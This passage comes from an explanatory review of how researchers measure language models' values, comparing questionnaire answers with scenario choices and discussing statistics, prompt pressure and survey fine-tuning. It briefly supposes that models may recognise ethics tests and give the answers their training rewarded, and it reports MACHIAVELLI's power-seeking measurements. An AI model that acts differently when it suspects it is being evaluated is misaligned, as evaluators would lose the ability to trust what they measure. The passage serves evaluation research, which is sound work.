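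| Tradition | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | +0.33 |

For both values, pressure reversed part of the first shift. On average across the ten values, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction in the first comparison and 8.1 in the second, compared with about 6.2 expected by chance, so the shifts are fairly systematic. But the results depend on which scenarios a researcher uses, since tradition would rank higher with only the calm conflicts than with only the urgent ones.

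Some changes in a model's choices are consistent with stable values. Security gained importance under pressure in all ten models, which is reasonable when the prompt warns of an imminent failure. The models in the whistleblowing study likewise reported serious crimes more often than minor ones. A person with settled values would do the same. Reversing the options is a better test of stability because it leaves the facts unchanged.

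CFProbe also shows how easily a model can express a value on request. In one conflict about mass surveillance, the model took the role of either a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of the 100 pairings of ten models with ten values, the score was highest when the role favoured the value, lower with no role, and lowest when the role opposed it. When told to live by power alone, GPT-5.2 raised power from ninth place to first, and Qwen3-Max raised it from tenth to first. The scores therefore reflect compliance with the prompt as well as any leaning of the model's own.

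To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues also scored whether the replies criticised or defended a value, from −2 to +2. When the prompt invited praise for power and conformity, the average scores were still slightly negative (−0.06 and −0.11). When it invited criticism of self-direction and universalism, they stayed positive (+0.57 and +0.79). Resisting the prompt is better evidence of a leaning than following it, although a habit of giving balanced replies could also contribute to the resistance. The models also didn't always base their choices on a value they defended, since self-direction lost importance under pressure in most of them.

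### Short choices and long answers

The length of an answer can also change the values a researcher infers from it. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025), five small models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen 2 and OLMo families answered 1,360 everyday dilemmas. An existing dataset lists the values behind each option. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to make her health status public, which sets honesty and courage against privacy and independence.

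For the short answers, each model picked one option. The researchers treated the dilemma as a match between two teams of values and updated the rating of every value on both sides with TrueSkill, a system designed for ranking players in online games. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected its most preferred values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. A value's score was then the average position of its first appearance, with the sign reversed:

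score = −average of (position of first appearance ÷ number of arguments)

If privacy first appears in the second of five arguments, that answer contributes −2/5 = −0.4. A value that appears earlier gets a higher score.

The rankings from short and long answers correlated only weakly, as did rankings from long answers of different lengths. Rankings from answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with rankings from answers with 5. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences made the short and long answers modestly more consistent with each other.

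These results show that a single format isn't enough to establish what a model values, but they don't prove that the models' priorities changed with answer length. Winning a choice and appearing early in a list are different measures. A writer may open with an objection she plans to answer, and a value that appears in only one reply gets a high score if it comes first. Noise also lowers the correlations. OLMo's rankings were inconsistent even across repeated long answers of the same kind, so they could hardly be expected to agree with its short choices.

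Telling the model to put its preferred values first also makes the long format partly top-down, because the model is being asked to report its priorities. An ordinary request for advice of a given length would be closer to how people use these models.

### Which scenarios, and does the model recognise a test?

As with the Reddit dilemmas, a model's ranking of values depends on how much is at stake for each value in the scenarios. In one of CFProbe's conflicts between power and universalism, an upstream nation plans a project, such as a dam, that will secure "absolute regional dominance" but devastate downstream countries' ecosystems. A model may oppose the project because it gives little weight to power, or simply because of the damage.

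Using many prompts doesn't solve this if they all come from a few situations. CFProbe uses 1,440 questions, but each value appears in only two or three of the 12 pairs, so in six or nine templates. Five versions of the dam story give a better estimate of how a model responds to that story, but not of how it treats power in general.

The source of the scenarios can change which model appears to follow norms more strictly. In the full set of scenarios in *Whose Norms?*, DeepSeek chose the personal preference in 23.8% of those based on cultural knowledge from Wikipedia and 2.1% of those based on etiquette stories. For OLMo, the figures were 3.2% and 20.7%.

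A model might also identify a scenario as an ethics test, because a prompt that lists two options, rules out compromise and requires a fixed output format doesn't look much like a message from someone who wants advice. It might then give the answer that its training rewarded in such tests. In that case, its near-unanimous support for reporting crimes would be weak evidence of how it would advise somebody whose brother had taken money from a till.

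CFProbe's new wordings make it harder for a model to repeat a memorized answer, but the model can still recognize that an unfamiliar question is a test. None of the studies in this section measured how often their models recognized the test or whether this changed the answers, so the size of any effect on these results is unknown.

### Asking for each step separately

Researchers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by writing prompts as ordinary requests, as Kostiuk and colleagues did with the Danish radio dilemmas. To check whether recognition affects the advice, researchers could give a model the same dilemma as a formal test and as a casual message. If the advice stayed the same, recognition would be a less plausible explanation for it, but if the advice changed, they would still need to rule out the effects of length and tone.

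Varied scenarios help with the problem of selection. A study of honour could keep the norm the same while changing the seriousness of the insult, the danger of responding and the relationship between the people, then report how much each change affected the advice. A model that recommends silence only when the guest is armed gives honour more weight than one that recommends it every time, even though the same norm appears in both models' answers.

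To test the chain itself, the researcher would ask about each step in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another:

| Step | Question about the wedding |
|---|---|
| Recognition | What would most people in this town expect the groom to do? |
| Endorsement | Would it be right for him to do that? |
| Choice | I'm the groom. What should I do now? |

If the model predicts that the town will demand a response but judges responding wrong and advises silence, it recognises the norm without endorsing it. If it judges responding right but still advises silence, the researcher can vary the danger to see whether danger explains the difference. Repeating each question, with any answer options in both orders, would show which differences are larger than the noise.

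Realistic prompts make this harder to measure, because an annotator has to classify open-ended advice, and the model may suggest something that fits neither side, such as talking to the guest privately. The endorsement question also asks the model directly for a moral judgment, though about one case rather than a general value. The answer is still the model's claim about what is right, so the researcher has to check it against the model's advice.

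## Do the two kinds of method agree about the same model?

Researchers have to put a model's questionnaire and scenario results into the same form, usually a ranking of values, before comparing them. In this test of convergent validity, the rankings should agree if the two methods measure the same priorities.

### Comparing two rankings

Suppose a survey and a set of scenarios rank five values for one model as follows:

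| Value | Survey rank | Scenario rank | Difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Achievement | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Tradition | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Power | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, *ρ*, is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For *n* values without ties, the formula is

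*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24) = 0.6

With only five values, this apparently fair agreement could be due to chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 21 match the survey at least this well, so a random ranking would do so 17.5% of the time. With 16 values, a random ranking would produce an equally strong match less than 1% of the time.

A low correlation between the two methods' results doesn't show which method, if either, is wrong. The survey may have recorded socially approved answers, or the scenarios may have put more at stake for some values than for others. Both methods may also be accurate but measure different things, since a model can rate honesty as very important and still rarely face a case where honesty determines its choice. Researchers need outside evidence, such as the model's behaviour in ordinary tasks, to choose between these explanations.

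High agreement can mislead too. A model that approves of every pleasant-sounding value and picks every pleasant-sounding action will give matching results even if it doesn't rank those values. The same can happen when the survey items and the scenarios both make it obvious which value they test.

### Same test, different respondents

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave both kinds of test to 47 Americans and to ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The survey was the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. The scenarios came from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote one action for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the team sorted these 20 actions into five questions with four options each. A value's score was the share of all questions in which the respondent chose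 its action, minus the 10% that random choice would produce.

The team then correlated the average scores for the ten values. They used Pearson's *r*, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

| Comparison | *r* |
|---|---|
| Models' questionnaire scores with people's questionnaire scores | 0.91 |
| Models' choices with people's choices | 0.99 |
| Models' questionnaire scores with models' choices | 0.32 |
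| People's questionnaire scores with people's choices | 0.41 |

Huang and colleagues describe the two low correlations as a "knowledge-action gap" that models share with people. The difference between 0.32 and 0.41 means little, because with only ten values a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from zero. The table mainly shows that models and people gave nearly the same results on the same test, but neither group's results were similar across the two tests. Random error is unlikely to explain this mismatch, because very noisy averages wouldn't correlate at 0.91 and 0.99 between models and people.

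The options may be the reason. In one post, a mother is upset that her ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. She can insist on her rights as a parent, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle, or remind the father of their family traditions. Someone who cares deeply about tradition might still propose the meeting, because a lecture on family traditions is unlikely to help. If the options expressing some values are regularly more sensible than the rest, everyone's choices will look alike, whatever they value.

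This would also explain why the choices of every pair of models, American or Chinese, correlated at 0.99 or more. Huang and colleagues attribute this agreement to alignment training, but training can't explain why the average choices of 47 people matched the models' choices. Individual people differed much more, with correlations between pairs of participants ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that spread is noise, since each person answered only about 110 scenario questions, and participants gave the same answer to a repeated question 69.4% of the time. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions under five prompts.

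A better test would compare respondents on one value at a time. If Claude rates tradition higher than GPT-4o does, it should also choose the traditional action more often. This cancels out any advantage that one value's actions have over another's, because both models face the same options. But if the models choose almost identically, there is very little variation to explain.

The models mostly understood the options. When the team named a value and asked for the action that best expressed it, four of the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, with Gemini losing 3.9 percentage points on average. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance". But a person who values power wouldn't make the most domineering choice in every situation, so some of the answers marked wrong may be good role-play.

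### When is a mismatch a contradiction?

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared individual answers, because a correlation between averages doesn't show whether a model contradicts itself about a particular case. It combined 12 countries with 11 topics into 132 scenarios, and tested 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory in each one. A model first rated how far it agreed with a value such as "social power" in a setting such as health in Nigeria. In a separate prompt, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. Each task had eight versions, and the researchers reduced the average answer to "agree" or "disagree".

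This gave 7,392 pairs of answers for each of seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. Mismatches ranged from 14% of pairs for GPT-4o to 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper still concludes that models' stated values align poorly with their actions, because its main measure, an F1 score, averaged 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The two measures diverge because the models agreed with most values, while this F1 score gives credit only when both answers are "disagree". The published mismatches and average score for GPT-4o-mini imply roughly these counts:

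| GPT-4o-mini | Chose the action for the value | Chose the action against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value | 5,510 | 415 |
| Disagreed with the value | 729 | 740 |

F1 for "disagree" = (2 × 740)/(2 × 740 + 415 + 729) ≈ 0.56
F1 for "agree" = (2 × 5,510)/(2 × 5,510 + 415 + 729) ≈ 0.91

The same answers look inconsistent or highly consistent depending on which label the researcher scores. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance between labels lowers their scores. Neither way of scoring gives a fair summary, because a model that approves of nearly everything will often match itself by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini, indicating a moderate relationship between its two sets of answers, and about 0.14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, indicating a weak one.

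The direction of the mismatches also differed between models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse, endorsing the value but choosing the action against it in 903 of 1,106 cases. A general explanation that models fail to act on the values they endorse would fit Claude's pattern much better than GPT-3.5's.

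Many of these mismatches may not be contradictions. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. The dataset counts this as dominance, though managers normally do these things. In another scenario, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. The explanation attached to that action equates loyalty with constant support, a definition many loyal people would reject. Annotators from the relevant countries checked 90 of the generated actions and judged 88% correct, so faulty actions probably also account for some of the mismatches.

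### Survey questions as requests for advice

Choosing between two prepared actions still differs from giving advice. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, 55 World Values Survey questions directly and then rewrote each as a request for advice. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come out and whose own family wants them to tell him that this is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the annotator model, which placed each piece of advice on the original survey scale.

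In the survey, Claude's answers fell outside the range of all 90 national averages on 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02, though a country could only average 10 if everyone in it answered 10. In the advice, naming the user's country changed the coded position in only 25% of 545 comparisons with the answer to the same request without a country.

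Pourdavood concludes that Claude has a consistent value profile in both formats. But the paper reports no correlation between the survey answers and the advice, so it doesn't establish how well they agree. The 0.98 correlation it does report is between survey answers given with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), which is evidence of reliability rather than convergent validity. The items' scales also range from two points to eleven. If the correlation uses raw answers, some of it is automatic, because an answer to a two-point item can't be higher than 2 in either condition.

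The two formats seem to give different results. Claude often gave 10 in the survey, but the annotator never placed its advice above 9 on a ten-point scale. Perhaps Claude's advice was more moderate than its survey answers, or the annotator avoided the ends of the scale. About 61% of the advice presented several perspectives and leaned towards one, while 30% gave a clear recommendation.

A human coder who rated 40 of the replies agreed closely with the annotator (*r* = 0.98), so the coding seems repeatable. But it still involves inferring an opinion from advice. Telling a parent to support their son fits a rating of 10 for homosexuality, but it also fits a rating of 6 from someone who thinks parents should support their children regardless.

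### Letting the model stay neutral

All these comparisons assume that the model has a preference to state. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model can decline to choose. The study used 24 models from families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Claude, and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, that an earlier project had drawn from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI.

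For the stated ranking, they asked the models which of two values should take priority, presenting every pair in both orders with five templates. For the ranking based on choices, the models faced 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. Every value behind the chosen action counted as a winner and every value behind the rejected one as a loser. The team converted these wins and losses into Elo ratings, which were designed to rank chess players, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's *ρ*.

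| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Correlations vary widely between models |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Correlations rise markedly |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Correlations near zero or negative for many models |

The correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's answers to abstract questions and its choices in dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. Both calculations used the same dilemma choices, so much of the model's apparent self-contradiction came from abstract comparisons in which it had to pick a side despite having no clear preference.

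Mahajan and colleagues argue that neutral options remove weak preferences and leave the strong ones. This is plausible, but the calculation also discards a lot of data. Between 48% and 100% of the models' answers to the abstract questions were neutral, and the team ranked each value by its win rate in the remaining comparisons. If truthfulness wins eight of its ten remaining comparisons and creativity wins its only one, creativity ranks higher, with 100% against 80%.

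The problem is worse when both parts allow neutral answers. If a model answers "depends" in 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 of the 3,000 remain to rank 16 values, so a correlation near zero may be mostly noise. A model that answers "it depends" to both the abstract question and the dilemma is consistent, but the correlation ignores those answers. However, a neutral answer, like the midpoint of a survey scale, doesn't always mean the model has no preference.

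The protocol also affects whether more capable models appear more consistent. When neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract questions, models that scored higher on a general capability index had better agreement (*ρ* = 0.58, across 16 models). The other two protocols showed no such relationship.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it to choose the action backed by the highest-ranked value. This rarely helped, and agreement fell for the Claude models. They conclude that a list of values in the prompt often can't override a model's existing habits. The scoring method could also explain the result. If truthfulness ranks first, creativity ranks last, and the two often support the same action, a model that followed the rule perfectly would give creativity many wins. Creativity's Elo rating would then rise far above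 its stated rank, so even perfect obedience might not produce a correlation of 1.

For these reasons, a low correlation alone doesn't show that a model contradicts itself. The evidence would be stronger if the model favored one value over another in every wording and order of the question, even with neutral answers available, but repeatedly chose the other value in dilemmas where little else was at stake.

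### Values missing from the lists

Asking models to list their values in their own words avoids the limits of a fixed questionnaire, but the list can still have gaps. For *Beyond Human Norms* (2024), Biedma and colleagues collected 745 different words that models listed for their own values. Ye and colleagues found no close match among these words for achievement, self-direction or hedonism, three of Schwartz's ten values.

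Ye and colleagues report that indirect questions recovered all three values. These questions asked for advice, such as whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well. The replies contained statements such as "art should bring joy rather than financial stress", which they count as hedonism. They suspect that social desirability bias kept these values out of the direct answers, but also that some values surface only when a situation brings them up.

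However, the comparison favours the indirect method. A question about whether to follow love or money already brings up both enjoyment and success, so a model can hardly reply without mentioning one of them. The instructions for writing such questions even name a value and call for a dilemma that will reveal it. The replies may show that the model can take hedonism into account, but not that it would have mentioned it without such a question.

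Whether a value counts as missing also depends on a threshold. Ye and colleagues treated a value as absent if no word's meaning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.53 to it. When they applied their detector for the indirect method to real conversations between people and models, it found an average of 47.6 of their 123 values in each conversation. A method that finds so many values in one exchange will seldom miss any. The appendix gives examples of the recovered values but doesn't compare how often the same models expressed them under the two kinds of question.

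Direct lists do have a weakness that this criticism doesn't remove. Biedma and colleagues treated values as related if models often listed them together. Ye and colleagues grouped the words under Schwartz's ten values and found that the pattern mostly contradicted his circular arrangement of them. Words may appear in the same list because they sound alike or often occur together in text, even if a model that favours one doesn't favour the other.

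Two indirect tests can also appear to agree more than they do. Ye and colleagues measured 17 models' values under ordinary value-related prompts and again under prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies. Each model's two profiles correlated at 0.87 on average, although the correlation was only 0.19 for one early version of Mistral 7B. But each profile had five scores, and the same annotator model produced both profiles. If the annotator was biased towards one of the five, that bias would appear in both profiles and raise the correlation.

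### Training on survey answers

Another way to test agreement is to change a model's survey answers and see whether its scenario choices change too. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) did this with three small open models, Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and had each model rate them from 1 to 6. For each value, they then trained a separate copy of each model on its own ratings, with only the ratings for that value changed to 1. They also trained a control copy on the unchanged ratings.

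The training worked on new survey statements. Ratings for the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

To test judgments outside the survey, the team used posts from the "Am I the Asshole" forum. In one example, someone who has only just got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. GPT-4o labelled the main value as security and predicted that a model that cared less about security would be more likely to blame the poster. Two people who checked 290 of these labels found them generally reasonable. The team measured the change in each verdict's probability, Δ*p*, between the control copy and the copy with the lowered value:

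gain = Δ*p*(expected verdict) − Δ*p*(opposite verdict) + ½Δ*p*(remaining verdict)

If the probability of blaming the poster rises from 30% to 40% and the probability of clearing them falls from 60% to 50%, the gain is 10 + 10 = 20%. The gain can therefore be twice the amount of probability that moved.

| Model | Average gain | Gain for security | Gain for conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1% | 10.6% | −3.6% |
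| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 12.4% | −2.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5% | 60.7% | −3.0% |

The average covers the seven values with enough posts. Five of those values produced statistically significant gains in all three models. Qwen's lead comes entirely from security. Without that value, Qwen's average gain would be about 9.5%, slightly below Llama's.

This is stronger evidence of a connection than a correlation would be, because the team changed the survey ratings and compared the result with a control. In these models, whatever determines a survey rating also somewhat influences judgments about detailed cases. But the experiment doesn't show that the original ratings predicted the original judgments. Training can create a new link, or teach the model to disapprove of anything that resembles the statements it rated 1.

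The link failed for conformity, where survey ratings fell but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that about three quarters of the conformity statements used words of restraint, such as "follow" and "obey", while statements about other values more often used active words, such as "choose" and "pursue". When they rewrote the conformity statements in active terms, all three gains became positive, between 2% and 4%. Rewriting the self-direction, benevolence and universalism statements in terms of restraint reduced their gains in every model.

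They conclude that the framing of a value affects whether survey training carries over to other tasks. However, the rewriting may also have changed the values. One self-direction statement was originally "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies." The new version is that clear personal goals are important for staying motivated, with no mention of setting those goals oneself. Choosing for oneself is central to self-direction, so the result could be weaker because the new statement expresses the value less strongly.

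### From choosing an answer to taking an action

In most of these studies, as in the one on reporting crimes, an "action" is only a sentence the model selects or a verdict it gives. In a stricter test, a model would manage the calendar of the father in Chengdu, and researchers would observe whether it kept the evening of the New Year's Eve dinner free when his manager asked for a meeting.

Nie and colleagues partly tested this with MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which each choice affects what happens next. The player pursues goals and earns points, while the benchmark records harmful behaviour and attempts to gain power. Lowering achievement ratings in the survey reduced the game scores of all three models, by 7.3 points for Qwen, 3.1 for Llama and 9.6 for Falcon, as one would expect of a player that gives success less weight.

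Lowering power had no such consistent effect. Llama's and Falcon's game scores fell by 2.2 and 5.2 points, while Qwen's rose by 6.6. Llama's drop was almost as large as its drop for achievement, so that earlier drop may have had little to do with achievement in particular. On the benchmark's own measure of power-seeking, Qwen's score didn't change, Falcon's fell slightly and Llama's rose. Nie and colleagues point out that their survey statements about power described legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas the game measures power-seeking and its harmful side effects.
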